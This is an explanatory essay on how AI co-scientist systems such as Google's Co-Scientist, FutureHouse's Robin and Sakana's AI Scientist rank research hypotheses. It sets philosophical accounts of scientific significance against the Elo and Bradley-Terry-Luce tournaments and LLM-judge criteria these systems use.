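# How AI co-scientist systems rank hypotheses, and how far their judgment of significance has been tested

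## What it means to judge a hypothesis significant

AI co-scientist systems take a research goal from a person, generate many hypotheses or ideas, and rank them by merit. Google, the nonprofit laboratory FutureHouse and the Tokyo company Sakana AI have each built one. The ranking matters because a laboratory can test only a few of the possible hypotheses, and those near the top are likely to get the time and money. Scientists, funders and referees used to decide the ranking among themselves.

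The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce saw choosing which hypothesis to test as a problem of limited time and effort. In *Hume on Miracles* (1901), he wrote that refuting a single hypothesis can take up the whole working lives of several able people, and that there may be a great many hypotheses about which nobody knows anything, in physics sometimes infinitely many. He concluded that people might as well give up on many questions unless they can guess the right hypothesis within a few tries, leaving nearly all the others unexamined. Peirce thought that people do have some instinct for guessing right, at least about mechanical forces and about how people and animals think. For other subjects, he suggested starting with the simplest hypothesis, partly because it takes little effort to rule out if it is wrong.

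Truth alone does little to narrow down which hypotheses are worth investigating. Grimm (2008), in *Epistemic Goals and Epistemic Values*, imagines an invitation to spend the evening memorizing the phone book for Topeka, Kansas. Anyone who declines misses thousands of truths but seems to lose nothing. Brown (2010), in *Genuine Problems and the Significance of Science*, mentions the infinitely many truths about the contents of his office and their arrangement from moment to moment. Such statements are both true and easy to test, so something else must make a hypothesis worth investigating.

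### Kitcher's account of significance

The best-known recent answer comes from the philosopher Philip Kitcher. In *Organizing Inquiry*, a chapter of his book *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), he argues that inquiry seeks significant truth and that significance depends on context. As Brown explains, Kitcher makes the case with maps. A topographic map is nearly useless for getting around a city, and a subway map distorts distances and leaves out the hills. Each is good for its own purpose, and no ideal atlas could serve every purpose. Similarly, Kitcher argues, which scientific truths are worth having depends on the practical interests and history of a particular group of people.

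Kitcher considers aims that science might have regardless of what people care about, such as finding the laws of nature or tracing fundamental causes. He finds no good way to explain why achieving them would be valuable without appealing to human interests. A truth also doesn't become significant just by leading to further truths. Magnus (2008), in *Regarding scientific significance*, points out that a fact gains no importance from helping somebody catalogue trivia. The further truths would have to be significant themselves, and their significance would also need explaining. Counting them doesn't help either, since almost any inquiry can lead to infinitely many.

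In Kitcher's view, significance has two ultimate sources. The first is people's practical aims, such as curing diseases and growing food. The second is what he calls natural curiosity, people's interest in questions such as how living things develop or what the past was like, whether or not the answers have practical use. Magnus illustrates this curiosity with a child looking up at a fossil *Tyrannosaurus*.

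Most scientific questions have neither source directly. They have derived significance, which means they matter because answering them would help to answer some other question. Magnus gives an example from the history of syphilis. Before anyone had found the bacterium that causes the disease, researchers studied how cases varied with climate and season, hoping for a clue to the cause and perhaps to a treatment. Once they had found the bacterium, the seasonal question stopped mattering, although the facts about climate were as true as before and as easy to collect. Kitcher draws such dependencies as a "significance graph", in which arrows show which questions, claims and techniques give significance to others. The graph changes as a field develops, so a hypothesis can suddenly lose its significance because of a discovery elsewhere.

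Brown's main objection is that curiosity is a weak basis for the value of science. He doubts that people will agree, without further reasons, on what is interesting. Magnus notes a limitation that may be a bigger problem for anyone who has to rank hypotheses. A significance graph shows that a question matters and why, but not how much it matters compared with another.

Kitcher intends his ideal of well-ordered science to settle the comparison. Science is well-ordered when its agenda is the one that representatives of a society's different viewpoints would choose after learning what each line of research might bring and hearing one another's wishes. Kitcher uses this discussion as a standard for judging the agenda, however a society arrives at it, so the discussion doesn't have to take place. In a later definition, quoted by Jung, Kaiser and Seide, the imagined discussion includes all human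 points of view.

In this procedure, Kitcher has the deliberators say which outcomes they want and how badly, and experts then estimate the chances that a given project will deliver them. A machine might make these estimates too, and people could check how good its forecasts were. Choosing the outcomes depends on whose wishes count, and skill at forecasting gives nobody a special claim to make that choice.

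Keren (2013), in *Kitcher on Well-Ordered Science*, argues that there is no reason to adopt Kitcher's ideal. Larroulet Philippi (2018), in *Well-Ordered Science*, objects that it provides no benchmark, because nobody can know what the ideal deliberators would answer. A reviewer of Kitcher's book in *American Scientist* rejects the democratic approach. He reports the physicist Richard Feynman's view that a problem is important if its solution throws unexpected light on other problems, and adds that picking such problems is a matter of taste, which only some people have. Larroulet Philippi's objection bears most directly on machine rankings. Without a benchmark for significance, anyone checking a ranking has to use a stand-in, such as expert opinion or later laboratory results.

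### Reasons to test and reasons to believe

A scientist can have a good reason to test a hypothesis without having a good reason to believe it. In his *Lowell Lecture VIII* (1903), Peirce said that adopting a hypothesis for testing "commits us to nothing" and only puts it on the docket of cases to be tried. He thought the order of testing should depend on economy of money, time, thought and energy. If one hypothesis takes two or three days to test and another takes a month, the quick one should go first, even if it looks much less likely. Peirce distrusted judgments of likelihood made before testing because he thought them mostly subjective. He let them decide only in extreme cases, such as a man's claim that he could turn lead into gold, which Peirce would have declined to spend time on.

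Larry Laudan gave the distinction its modern form in 1977, as Fischer (2026) recounts in *Scientific Promise*. In Laudan's context of acceptance, scientists choose which theory to treat as if it were true. In the context of pursuit, they choose which theory to work on, often one that is plainly less worthy of belief than its rivals. Without a distinction like this, it is hard to see how a new theory could get started, since it nearly always has less evidence behind it than the old one. Philosophers now call a theory or hypothesis that deserves the work "pursuit-worthy".

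Fischer's examples show that an idea can have either kind of merit without the other. When Barry Marshall and his colleague Warren proposed that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, much of the research then favored the rival theory, which blamed acid. Their idea was not yet acceptable, but it was well worth pursuing. David Hilbert's work on the theory of invariants, a branch of algebra, was acceptable but left little to pursue, because it solved a long-standing problem so thoroughly that it ended a research program.

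It is harder to say what makes a hypothesis worth pursuing. Laudan's own rule was to follow the research tradition that is solving new problems fastest. Fischer objects that a new idea has no record to go by, so the rule cannot explain why the first people to work on it were right to begin. Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, go back to Peirce and treat the choice of what to pursue as an investment. They argue that scientists should weigh a project's cost against its expected gain, which depends on how valuable its possible results are and how likely it is to reach them. Suppose that two hypotheses cost the same to test, and that a failed test would teach nothing in either case. A hypothesis with a one-in-twenty chance of being right should then be tested before one with an even chance if its truth would be worth more than ten times as much. In other cases, a failed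 test would teach a great deal. Physicists expected the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, to be informative whether it found the Higgs boson or ruled it out. Duerr and Fischer do not think that real cases usually reduce to such arithmetic. They leave the weighing to competent judges, who have to compare different kinds of benefit and keep their verdicts consistent from case to case.

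They also distinguish whether a project is more worth pursuing than another from whether it is worth pursuing at all. A ranked list can blur this distinction because it only compares hypotheses, so one of them comes first even if all of them are poor.

### Significance, novelty, plausibility and feasibility

A question or hypothesis is scientifically significant if it is worth investigating for the understanding or practical benefit an answer would bring. To judge significance is to decide that one hypothesis deserves attention or resources more than another. This judgment usually draws on three other properties that are easily mistaken for significance. Novelty means that nobody has proposed or tested the hypothesis before. Plausibility is how likely it is to be true, given current knowledge. Feasibility is whether anyone can test it with the means available.

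A hypothesis can be new but pointless. Probably nobody has proposed that the number of paper clips in an office rises and falls with the temperature in Topeka, and although this would be easy to test, it isn't worth testing. A claim can also be true but trivial, like an entry in the Topeka phone book. The bacterial theory of ulcers was important but improbable on the evidence most researchers then accepted, so a judge who ranked by plausibility alone would have put it below the acid theory. A hypothesis about undiscovered particles may matter a great deal but not be feasible to test until there is a collider that costs billions. Some ideas are worth pursuing even though everyone knows they are false. Duerr and Fischer mention deliberately distorted models, such as the Ising model of magnetism, which physicists continue to explore for what they can learn from it.

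People who build automated judges have to write these distinctions down, and their definitions can blur them again. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) prints the definitions its researchers used to train a model to evaluate hypotheses. The definition of feasibility is straightforward, since it asks for measurable variables and a testable hypothesis. Novelty, however, covers ideas that are "new, unseen, and interesting", and being interesting is part of significance. Probability is how believable a hypothesis sounds, and a likely one "should be intuitive", a test on which the ulcer theory would have done badly. A score for novelty or probability may therefore measure something other than its name suggests, and readers can only tell by checking the definition used.

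*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) gives a fuller list of what makes a scientific question useful. The question should be unsettled, answerable in principle, connected to existing knowledge, specific enough to guide an investigation, consequential for other beliefs or for applications, and important enough to justify the resources. According to the paper, this importance is partly epistemic and partly social. An AI system can estimate the epistemic part, which is how far an answer would reduce uncertainty or connect separate fields. The social part depends on what Kitcher's deliberators want.

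### Delegated judgment and the systems

A delegated judgment is an assessment by someone or something else that shapes what a person does without that person repeating it. Science has always relied on such judgments. A program officer funds the proposals that referees scored highest, and a doctoral student works on the problem that a supervisor picked out. Even Kitcher's ideal deliberators defer to experts, who defer in turn to narrower groups of experts. The amount delegated varies. A scientist who reads a hundred machine-made hypotheses and sorts them afresh has delegated very little of the ranking, while one who reads only the top five has delegated the rejection of the other ninety-five, however carefully he or she examines the five.

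Until recently, most scientific AI carried out tasks that people had already chosen. Khosrowi (2026), in *Automating Pursuitworthiness*, calls these execution tasks and contrasts them with agenda-setting tasks. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, performs an execution task because people had already decided that protein shapes were worth knowing. A system that recommends hypotheses takes on part of the agenda-setting. *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy* (2026) likewise suggests that AI may have its deepest and least examined effect on how scientists decide which ideas to work on, rather than on how they produce or accept ideas.

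Khosrowi worries mainly that recommendations steer research. They may lead scientists to good projects that nobody would have considered otherwise, but they may also lead them to projects not worth doing, or away from worthwhile ones they would have found themselves. Once scientists begin to follow a system's advice, a match between its recommendations and what they study is poor evidence that the advice was good, because the advice may have caused the match.

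Three systems made this kind of agenda-setting practical. Sakana AI released the AI Scientist in August 2024. It proposes ideas in machine learning, runs the experiments and writes up the results. Google's Co-Scientist, described in a preprint in February 2025, takes a research goal in ordinary language and proposes hypotheses and experimental plans. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues tested it mainly in biomedicine in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2026). FutureHouse described Robin, a system for experimental biology, in a preprint in May 2025. *Nature* published the papers on both Co-Scientist and Robin on 19 May 2026. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), both teams stressed that a scientist would always be in the loop.

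All three use large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems that are trained on large amounts of text and can produce and evaluate text. An agent is an LLM that designers have given a role, instructions and tools such as web search so that it can carry out a task in steps. Co-Scientist has separate agents for generating, criticizing, ranking and improving hypotheses. An LLM judge is an LLM that scores or compares pieces of work.

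Often the judge compares two hypotheses at a time and picks the better one, and a program builds a ranking from many of these choices. In one prompt in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, the judge is given some context and two hypotheses, and must reply with a single word, "left" or "right", for whichever is better. "Better" could mean more likely to be true, newer, easier to test or more worth pursuing, so the judge's choice depends heavily on the criteria in the prompt. The default criteria that Gottweis and colleagues name for Co-Scientist's hypotheses are plausibility, novelty, testability and safety. Significance is not a default criterion, so it has to come from the research goal that the scientist writes or from the model's own standard for a good hypothesis.

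## How Google's Co-Scientist ranks hypotheses

*4 ways researchers are collaborating with Co-Scientist to solve big problems* (Meares, 2026) describes three phases in Co-Scientist's work: generating, debating and evolving ideas. The debating phase includes an "idea tournament", which compares hypotheses in pairs and ranks them by the results. A Supervisor agent assigns the work and allocates computation to each phase.

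*Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of their *Nature* paper, illustrates the process with a research goal about amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. The goal is to propose a new hypothesis about the key cause of ALS, with a detailed mechanism and a feasible experiment. The hypothesis has to involve the phosphorylation of a nucleoporin. Nucleoporins are the proteins that form nuclear pores, the channels through which molecules enter and leave a cell's nucleus. Phosphorylation attaches phosphate groups to a protein, which can change how it behaves.

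Anyone who writes such a goal has already judged that ALS is worth studying, that finding its cause is a good use of effort, and that the nuclear pore is a promising place to look. Co-Scientist ranks only hypotheses that fit these judgments of significance, without evaluating the judgments themselves.

### Turning the goal into criteria

Co-Scientist first uses Gemini, Google's language model, to parse the goal into a "research plan configuration". For the ALS goal, the preferences are for a novel hypothesis with a detailed mechanism, the attributes to judge by are novelty and feasibility, and the constraints are that the hypothesis should be correct and novel. Each part includes novelty but not importance. This is a fair reading of the goal, which specifies something new and testable but doesn't mention importance, a requirement few scientists would think to add.

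A goal can be much longer than this one. It can run to many pages, with earlier papers attached and with constraints that apply only to a particular laboratory. Whatever the goal, Gottweis and colleagues also name five default criteria for the system's output:

- Alignment with the research goal, including the scientist's preferences and constraints.
- Plausibility, which means that a hypothesis has no obvious flaws and that it states and justifies any conflict with established knowledge.
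- Novelty, which means that it goes beyond summarizing what the literature already contains.
- Testability, which means that an experiment could check it within the limits the scientist has set.
- Safety, which means that it would not enable dangerous or unethical research.

A hypothesis can meet the plausibility criterion here without being likely to be true. The bacterial theory of ulcers could have met it if its proponents had acknowledged that it contradicted the acid theory and explained why. Testability is close to feasibility, but if the scientist doesn't mention the budget, a hypothesis that is testable in principle can still be more than the laboratory can afford to test.

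Co-Scientist screens the research goal for safety, then screens each hypothesis and excludes unsafe ones from the tournament. A hypothesis that passes doesn't rank higher for being safer than another.

### Generating and reviewing hypotheses

The Generation agent produces the first hypotheses in several ways. It searches the web for relevant articles, summarizes them and builds a hypothesis on the summary. It also simulates a discussion among experts, who propose ideas, criticize them and settle on a refined version. Another method is to look for intermediate assumptions that would lead to a discovery if they were true, and join them into a complete hypothesis. In later rounds, the agent reads the existing hypotheses and looks for areas they don't cover.

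An invented hypothesis can show what happens next. Suppose the agent proposes that an overactive enzyme attaches too many phosphate groups to one nucleoporin, that this makes the nuclear pores leak, and that proteins escaping from the nucleus then kill the nerve cell. Before this leaky-pore hypothesis can compete, the Reflection agent, which plays the part of a peer reviewer, has to examine it. Gottweis and colleagues give it several kinds of review:

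- The initial review is a quick check of correctness, quality, novelty and safety, without any web search. It discards hypotheses that are plainly flawed or already known.
- The full review covers much of the same ground with the help of a literature search. The agent examines the assumptions and reasoning, lists which parts of the hypothesis are already known, and judges how new the rest is.
- Deep verification breaks the hypothesis into assumptions and then into smaller ones, and checks each separately. For the leaky-pore hypothesis, one would be that extra phosphate groups can loosen a pore, and another that nerve cells have the enzyme in question. If one fails, the agent considers whether the hypothesis depends on it or could survive without it.
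- The observation review asks whether the hypothesis explains experimental findings in published articles that lack a good explanation so far.
- The simulation review steps through the proposed mechanism or experiment in words and looks for points at which it could fail.
- The tournament review draws on earlier reviews and match results. The agent looks for problems that keep coming up and adjusts its full reviews to catch them.

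Only some of these reviews use information from outside the model. The literature search can find a paper that contradicts the leaky-pore hypothesis or one that proposed it years ago. The simulation review has no such check, because the model predicts an experiment's outcome from what it learned in training. A later section covers how well the system judges novelty with and without a search.

The reviews mainly assess whether a hypothesis is sound and new. Gottweis and colleagues describe the check of correctness and "quality" as a check of assumptions and reasoning, so "quality" doesn't seem to include importance. The observation review comes closest to assessing significance, because people would probably learn more from a hypothesis that explains several puzzling findings than from one that explains none.

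### Elo ratings

The Ranking agent runs the tournament among the reviewed hypotheses. Each hypothesis starts with an Elo rating of 1200. This rating, first used for chess players, rises with wins and falls with losses, and it changes more when the result is unexpected.

Gottweis and colleagues describe the ratings as Elo-based, but their pseudocode gives neither the formula nor the size of the updates. The standard chess version has two steps. The first calculates how likely hypothesis A is to beat hypothesis B from their ratings, R_A and R_B:

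E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

E_A is called A's expected score. It is 0.5 when the ratings are equal. The second step updates A's rating after the match:

new R_A = R_A + K × (S_A − E_A)

S_A is 1 if A won and 0 if it lost. K, the update constant, sets how many points a rating can change in a single match.

Suppose the leaky-pore hypothesis is rated 1400 and is compared with a new one rated 1200. Its expected score is 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.5)), or about 0.76. With K set to 32, a value chosen here only for illustration, it gains 32 × 0.24 points if it wins, or about 8. If it loses, it drops 32 × 0.76 points, or about 24, and the new hypothesis gains the same amount. If the higher-rated hypothesis wins 76% of such matches, its gains and losses cancel out on average, so ratings level off once they correctly predict how often each hypothesis wins.

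A hypothesis rated near 1200 may be average or may have been in few matches. With the same update constant, a new hypothesis would need 18 straight wins against opponents rated 1200 to reach 1400. A larger constant would reduce that number, but each mistaken verdict would then distort the ratings more.

Under these formulas, the winner gains as many points as the loser loses. If every hypothesis starts at 1200, the average stays at 1200 however good or bad the hypotheses are. A high rating therefore cannot show that a hypothesis is worth pursuing, and 1400 in the ALS tournament does not necessarily indicate the same quality as 1400 in a tournament on another goal.

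A single rating also doesn't show when different criteria favor different hypotheses. For example, one hypothesis may be very new, another very feasible, and a third fairly good on both counts. If the judge stresses novelty in one match and feasibility in the next, the first may beat the second, the second the third, and the third the first. Over many matches, the Elo system would give all three about the same rating, and someone reading the list would not see that they are good for different reasons.

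### Which hypotheses meet

A hundred hypotheses make 4,950 possible pairs, so the Ranking agent has to choose which matches to run. It favors hypotheses that are new or near the top of the ranking. It also tends to match hypotheses with similar content, using a similarity map that the Proximity agent builds for the research goal. In the pseudocode, the system follows a simpler rule and picks pairs that are new or have similar Elo ratings.

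Each preference has a practical benefit. New hypotheses need matches to move away from the starting rating of 1200. The order near the top matters most because the scientist will probably read only that part. A match between hypotheses with similar ratings gives more information than one between hypotheses with very different ratings, because the result is harder to predict.

Co-Scientist matches similar hypotheses more often than dissimilar ones, so it less often compares the importance of different topics. Two versions of the leaky-pore hypothesis that involve different enzymes would matter about equally if they were true, so a match between them will probably be decided by details, such as which has the clearer experiment. Only a match between dissimilar hypotheses raises the question of whether leaky pores are a more important topic than some quite different mechanism.

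### How the judge decides a match

The LLM judge uses one prompt to compare hypotheses ranked near the top in a simulated debate over several turns, and another to compare the rest in a single turn, which takes less computation.

In the single-turn comparison, the model receives the research goal, the scientist's preferences, the two hypotheses and a review of each. It must decide which hypothesis is better on the attributes set in the configuration (novelty and feasibility for the ALS goal), then give a short reason and name the winner. It is instructed to ignore any numerical scores in the reviews, because scores from different reviews may not be comparable.

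Under the debate prompt, the same model plays a whole panel of experts. The panel summarizes both hypotheses, asks questions, looks for weaknesses and reaches a verdict, usually after three to five turns and at most ten. It is supposed to consider how likely each hypothesis is to be correct, how novel it is and whether it has enough detail, as well as its "utility and practical applicability" and "desirability for implementation". It must choose as if only one of the two hypotheses could go ahead.

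According to Gottweis and colleagues, the debates reduce ordering bias, a language model's tendency to favor a text because of its position in the prompt. The debates may also reveal flaws that a quick comparison would miss. But the same model plays every expert on the panel, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people with different training would be.

### How results shape the next hypotheses

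Tournament results also determine which hypotheses Co-Scientist builds on. In the pseudocode, the Evolution agent produces new hypotheses from the top five. It can search the literature to fill a gap in the reasoning, combine the best parts of several hypotheses, or simplify one to make it easier to test. It can also make a hypothesis more practical, or deliberately move away from the existing ideas. For example, it might produce a version of the leaky-pore hypothesis that uses a drug to block the enzyme, which would make the experiment simpler.

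The agent keeps the original hypotheses unchanged and enters its new versions in the tournament separately, where they have to win their own matches. A worse version therefore can't displace the original, at least if the judge can tell which is better.

A second route runs through the Meta-review agent, which reads the reviews and debates and writes a critique of the problems that recur in them. Suppose many reviews of ALS hypotheses include the criticism that the proposed experiment could not tell a cause of the disease from one of its effects. The critique would include this problem, and Co-Scientist would add the critique to the other agents' prompts in the next round. The Generation agent could then avoid the problem, and the Reflection agent could check for it in every review. The improvement comes entirely from longer and better-informed prompts, without retraining Gemini.

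The Supervisor also keeps statistics on how well different ways of producing hypotheses perform in the tournament, such as whether new ideas or evolved ones do better, and shifts computation accordingly.

The judge's preferences can therefore influence the outcome several times. If the judge ranks hypotheses with detailed mechanisms higher, more of them reach the top five, and the Evolution agent makes more like them. The Meta-review agent may then report that too many hypotheses lack detail, which leads to even more detail in later ones. This is useful if detailed hypotheses tend to be better. Otherwise, the system gradually shifts toward hypotheses that look thorough without being better. New hypotheses and the Evolution agent's deliberately divergent ones work against this narrowing, but the same judge ranks them too.

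*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, makes a similar criticism of tournaments in general. It describes an Elo tournament as a way of adding up judgments of novelty, which amplifies whatever the judge rewards. If the judge is biased or responds to the surface of the text, the ranking will look certain but be wrong. The survey also puts tournaments among the most computationally demanding ways to select ideas, because each surviving idea requires many rounds of generation and many simulated reviews, and it argues that they provide no new kind of evidence.

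The criticism is strongest for systematic errors. If the judge picks the better hypothesis 60% of the time and its mistakes are random, enough matches will produce roughly the right order, so the extra computation helps. If it always picks the longer text, more matches will only make the wrong order look more certain. The survey acknowledges that laboratory tests of Co-Scientist's hypotheses provide a different kind of evidence, but those tests come after the ranking. A later section covers Google's own tests of whether the Elo rating tracks quality.

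### The ranked list and the research overview

Co-Scientist gives the scientist a ranked list of hypotheses and a research overview. The list can be short. In an example from Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines*, the microbiologist José Penadés of Imperial College London described a problem about how antibiotic resistance spreads, and within two days Co-Scientist returned five possible explanations, ranked by priority.

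The Meta-review agent writes the overview, which in the pseudocode draws on the top ten hypotheses. The overview sets out research directions, explains why each is important and suggests experiments. For the ALS goal, this turns competing hypotheses about nucleoporins into something like a research program. The agent can also format the overview as a grant application. While the system is still running, the Generation agent uses the overview to guide what it explores next, so the hypotheses that rank highest early on also influence which ones Co-Scientist generates later.

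According to Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026), researchers can now use the system in a tool called Hypothesis Generation, whose release accompanied the *Nature* paper.

### Where importance enters

The default criteria leave out importance, and neither ranking prompt mentions importance or impact. The closest terms are "utility" and "desirability for implementation", which appear in the debate prompt. Together with the instruction to choose as if only one hypothesis could go ahead, they make the debate partly about which hypothesis to pursue. But the prompt does not specify what makes a hypothesis desirable. It might be the chance of a cure, a better understanding of the nuclear pore, or a cheap experiment that would fit into a student's thesis.

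Only hypotheses near the top reach a debate. The others are compared in a single turn, where the only attributes named for the ALS judge are novelty and feasibility. Suppose one hypothesis would explain nearly all cases of ALS but needs a difficult experiment, and another would explain a rare inherited form and needs an easy one. If they are equally new, the second has the advantage in a single-turn comparison. The first might have won a debate about utility, but it may never rank high enough to reach one.

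The overview does explain why the leading directions matter, but it is written only after the tournament has picked the hypotheses. They may have won because they were novel and easy to test, but a scientist who reads the overview may conclude that they won because they matter. A language model could probably have written equally good reasons for many of the hypotheses that lost.

One could defend this arrangement, in the spirit of Kitcher's account, by arguing that the scientist should decide what is important and can write it into the goal. Both ranking prompts contain the goal and the scientist's preferences, so a request to favor causes that would explain most cases of ALS, or that would point to a treatment, would reach the judge in every match. This takes little effort, but the scientist has to know that the default criteria leave importance out.

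The defense works less well for goals like the ALS one, where the scientist has chosen the topic but has not said which answers would be worth most. Hypotheses that fit the goal can still differ greatly in importance, and the tournament has to rank them. When importance is left out of the criteria, the ranking depends on novelty, feasibility and whatever the model treats as desirable, rather than on the scientist's judgment. A high rank therefore mainly means that the judge considered a hypothesis newer, sounder and easier to test than its rivals.

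### The 2026 extension

In August 2026, Schmidgall and colleagues at Google extended Co-Scientist from proposing hypotheses to carrying out research. In *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World*, they checked its work against laboratory and computational results in materials science, biology and computer science. In one project, they connected it to a semi-automated reactor that makes materials from vapor. Co-Scientist designed a safer chemical route to MXenes, a family of very thin layered materials, and the reactor produced a layered material that resembled MXenes in key respects.

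The advance is in execution, which comes after choosing a hypothesis, but it could still matter a great deal for ranking. In the tournament that Gottweis and colleagues describe, a hypothesis loses points when a language model prefers another one. If results from a reactor went back into the tournament, a hypothesis could also lose points because its experiment failed. That would test plausibility and feasibility much better than a debate does, though it would not show whether the material was worth making.

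## How Robin, the AI Scientist and Kosmos choose what to pursue

FutureHouse's Robin already feeds laboratory results back into its choice of hypotheses. It proposes drugs that might treat a disease, and scientists test the highest-ranked ones on cells. Robin then analyzes the data and uses it to propose more drugs, but not to rescore the earlier ones.

Unlike Co-Scientist, Robin needs only the name of a disease as its goal. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) tried it on dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness in developed countries.

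### Robin's two rankings

Robin first writes general questions about the disease. Crow, an agent that searches and summarizes the literature, answers them, and Robin uses the answers to propose ten mechanisms that may cause the disease. It pairs each mechanism with an assay, a laboratory test on cells that can show whether a drug acts on that mechanism. Crow then evaluates each assay, an LLM judge compares the evaluations two at a time, and Robin keeps only the top-ranked assay.

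For macular degeneration, Robin reviewed 151 papers, and the top-ranked assay measured phagocytosis, the process by which cells swallow debris. Cells in the retinal pigment epithelium, a layer behind the retina, normally clear away worn-out parts of the light-sensing cells, but they do this less well in people with the disease. A promising drug would increase phagocytosis in these cells.

Robin then reviewed about 400 papers and proposed 30 existing drugs. Falcon, an agent that writes longer literature reports, evaluated each drug, and the judge compared these reports to produce a second ranking. Ghareeb and colleagues tested the top five candidates and, in a later round, ten more, including ripasudil, the glaucoma drug that became Robin's best-known result.

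Robin's ranking of mechanisms has a larger effect than its later ranking of drugs, because Robin drops the nine losing mechanisms and all 30 drugs then target the remaining one. If the judge places a good drug sixth, a scientist can still find it on the list and test it.

The judge's instructions for this ranking favor assays that are simple, give fast results, measure a cell's function directly and can run in a standard laboratory, with a "strong preference" for biological relevance. Because the judge ranks each mechanism together with its assay, a mechanism that does more damage in patients can lose if nobody has a simple cell test for it. Peirce also advised starting with the hypothesis that is quick to test, but only as a way to order the tests, and the slower ones would still follow.

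The judge also gets its information about importance from a biased source. Crow must include in each evaluation a "compelling argument" that the mechanism is central to the disease. The judge therefore reads ten evaluations that each argue for a mechanism's importance, although its instructions are to go by the evidence and ignore persuasive writing.

Ghareeb and colleagues originally let Robin decide which tool to use next. It nearly always used the tools in the same order, so they rewrote it as a fixed sequence of steps. Robin now decides what to pursue mainly through its proposals and the two rankings.

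### From comparisons to a ranking

For lists of up to 25 hypotheses, the judge compares every possible pair, which means 45 comparisons for ten assays and 300 for 25 hypotheses. For longer lists, Robin picks 300 pairs at random to limit the time and computation. The 30 drugs make 435 pairs, so the judge skips 135 and compares each drug with 20 of the other 29 on average. With 200 hypotheses, each would be in only three comparisons on average, and the ranking would be much less reliable.

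Robin turns the results into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, a statistical model that gives every hypothesis a positive number called its strength. If s_A and s_B are the strengths of hypotheses A and B, the model's probability that A wins a comparison is:

P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

A program then looks for the strengths that make the observed results most probable. Suppose A wins two of its three comparisons with B, B wins two of its three with C, and the judge never compares A with C. Strengths of 4 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C fit these results exactly, because 4 / (4 + 2) and 2 / (2 + 1) both equal two-thirds. These strengths also predict that A would beat C with probability 4 / (4 + 1), or 80%.

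Counting wins would have put B first, with three wins to A's two, because B was in more comparisons. The model corrects for the number of comparisons and for the strength of the hypotheses each one was compared with. When every pair is compared exactly once, as with Robin's ten assays, the model ranks hypotheses in the order of their wins. The correction matters for the 30 drugs, which are compared with different sets of alternatives.

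Co-Scientist's Elo system uses the same curve as the Bradley-Terry-Luce model. If a hypothesis with Elo rating R has strength 10^(R/400), the two formulas give identical probabilities, and a hypothesis four times as strong as another is about 241 Elo points ahead. Elo adjusts two ratings after each match and doesn't use that match again, so the final ratings depend partly on the order of play and on the update constant. The Bradley-Terry-Luce model uses all the results at once, so their order doesn't matter.

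Elo suits Co-Scientist because new hypotheses keep joining its tournament. Robin ranks a finished list, so it can calculate the hypotheses' strengths after all the results are in. Like Elo ratings, these strengths are only relative, so 40, 20 and 10 would give the same predictions as 4, 2 and 1.

### How Robin's judge got its criteria

Ghareeb and colleagues did not simply write down what makes a good drug candidate. They had experts in the field compare pairs of Robin's candidates, then gave the experts' choices to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, which wrote the instructions for the judge. Their aim was a judge that would decide as the experts did. They summarize its criteria as the strength of the scientific rationale, the drug's pharmacological profile and the methodology of the supporting literature. The full prompt is more specific:

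- Supporting evidence has the highest priority. Results from animals or patients count for a great deal if they concern the same disease or a closely related one, and past failures count strongly against a drug.
- The drug's mechanism should be clear, plausible and specific, and should act directly on the core of the disease.
- Safety is also a high priority, which favors drugs that patients already take for something else.
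- The experiment should be feasible, and the drug should be able to reach the right tissue.
- Novelty counts in a drug's favor only if the science is plausible and the drug looks reasonably safe.

This method can capture preferences that experts can't put into words, but the same choices can have many explanations. If the experts tended to pick approved drugs because they knew more about them, for instance, Gemini could have inferred that they cared about safety. The judge's choices would then match the experts' on most familiar drugs but might differ on an unfamiliar one. A later section covers how closely the judge's choices match the experts'.

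The prompt's stated goal is to find the candidate most likely to succeed in the experiment and eventually become a treatment. Neither this goal nor the criteria cover the size of the benefit, although the criterion of acting on the core of the disease comes close. As with Co-Scientist's ALS goal, a person has already chosen the disease, but one drug might slow the loss of sight slightly and another might stop it. A drug that is unlikely to work but would have a large benefit would probably rank below a safe drug with a small one.

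Robin at least uses different models to propose and judge hypotheses. OpenAI's o4-mini writes the proposals and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet compares them, so a model's preference for its own writing is less likely to affect the result. Nature Asia names the same two models for the *Nature* version. In *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, an update on that version, Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2026) emphasize that Robin covers everything from the hypothesis to the follow-up experiment in one workflow.

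### The AI Scientist's self-ratings

In Sakana's AI Scientist, by contrast, the model that proposes an idea also rates it from 1 to 10 for interestingness, feasibility and novelty. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes the original version, in which researchers supply a small working program on a machine learning topic and the model proposes about 50 ways to build on it. Its prompt casts it as an ambitious PhD student who wants to contribute significantly to the field. Each idea should be "impactful and creative", feasible with the code provided, and significant beyond the particular dataset. The model then has several rounds to refine each idea.

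Significance is therefore part of the request, but it isn't one of the three ratings. The closest is interestingness, and the prompt doesn't specify who should find the idea interesting or why.

The scores seem to have little effect. Each is stored with its idea in an archive that the model consults before proposing the next one, so the scores may influence later proposals. But Lu and colleagues do not describe a minimum score or any ranking by score. The only filter on ideas is a literature check, which discards those too similar to published work. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the team in *Nature*, says that experiments begin once "a promising idea is selected from the archive", but its description of the method does not connect this selection to the ratings.

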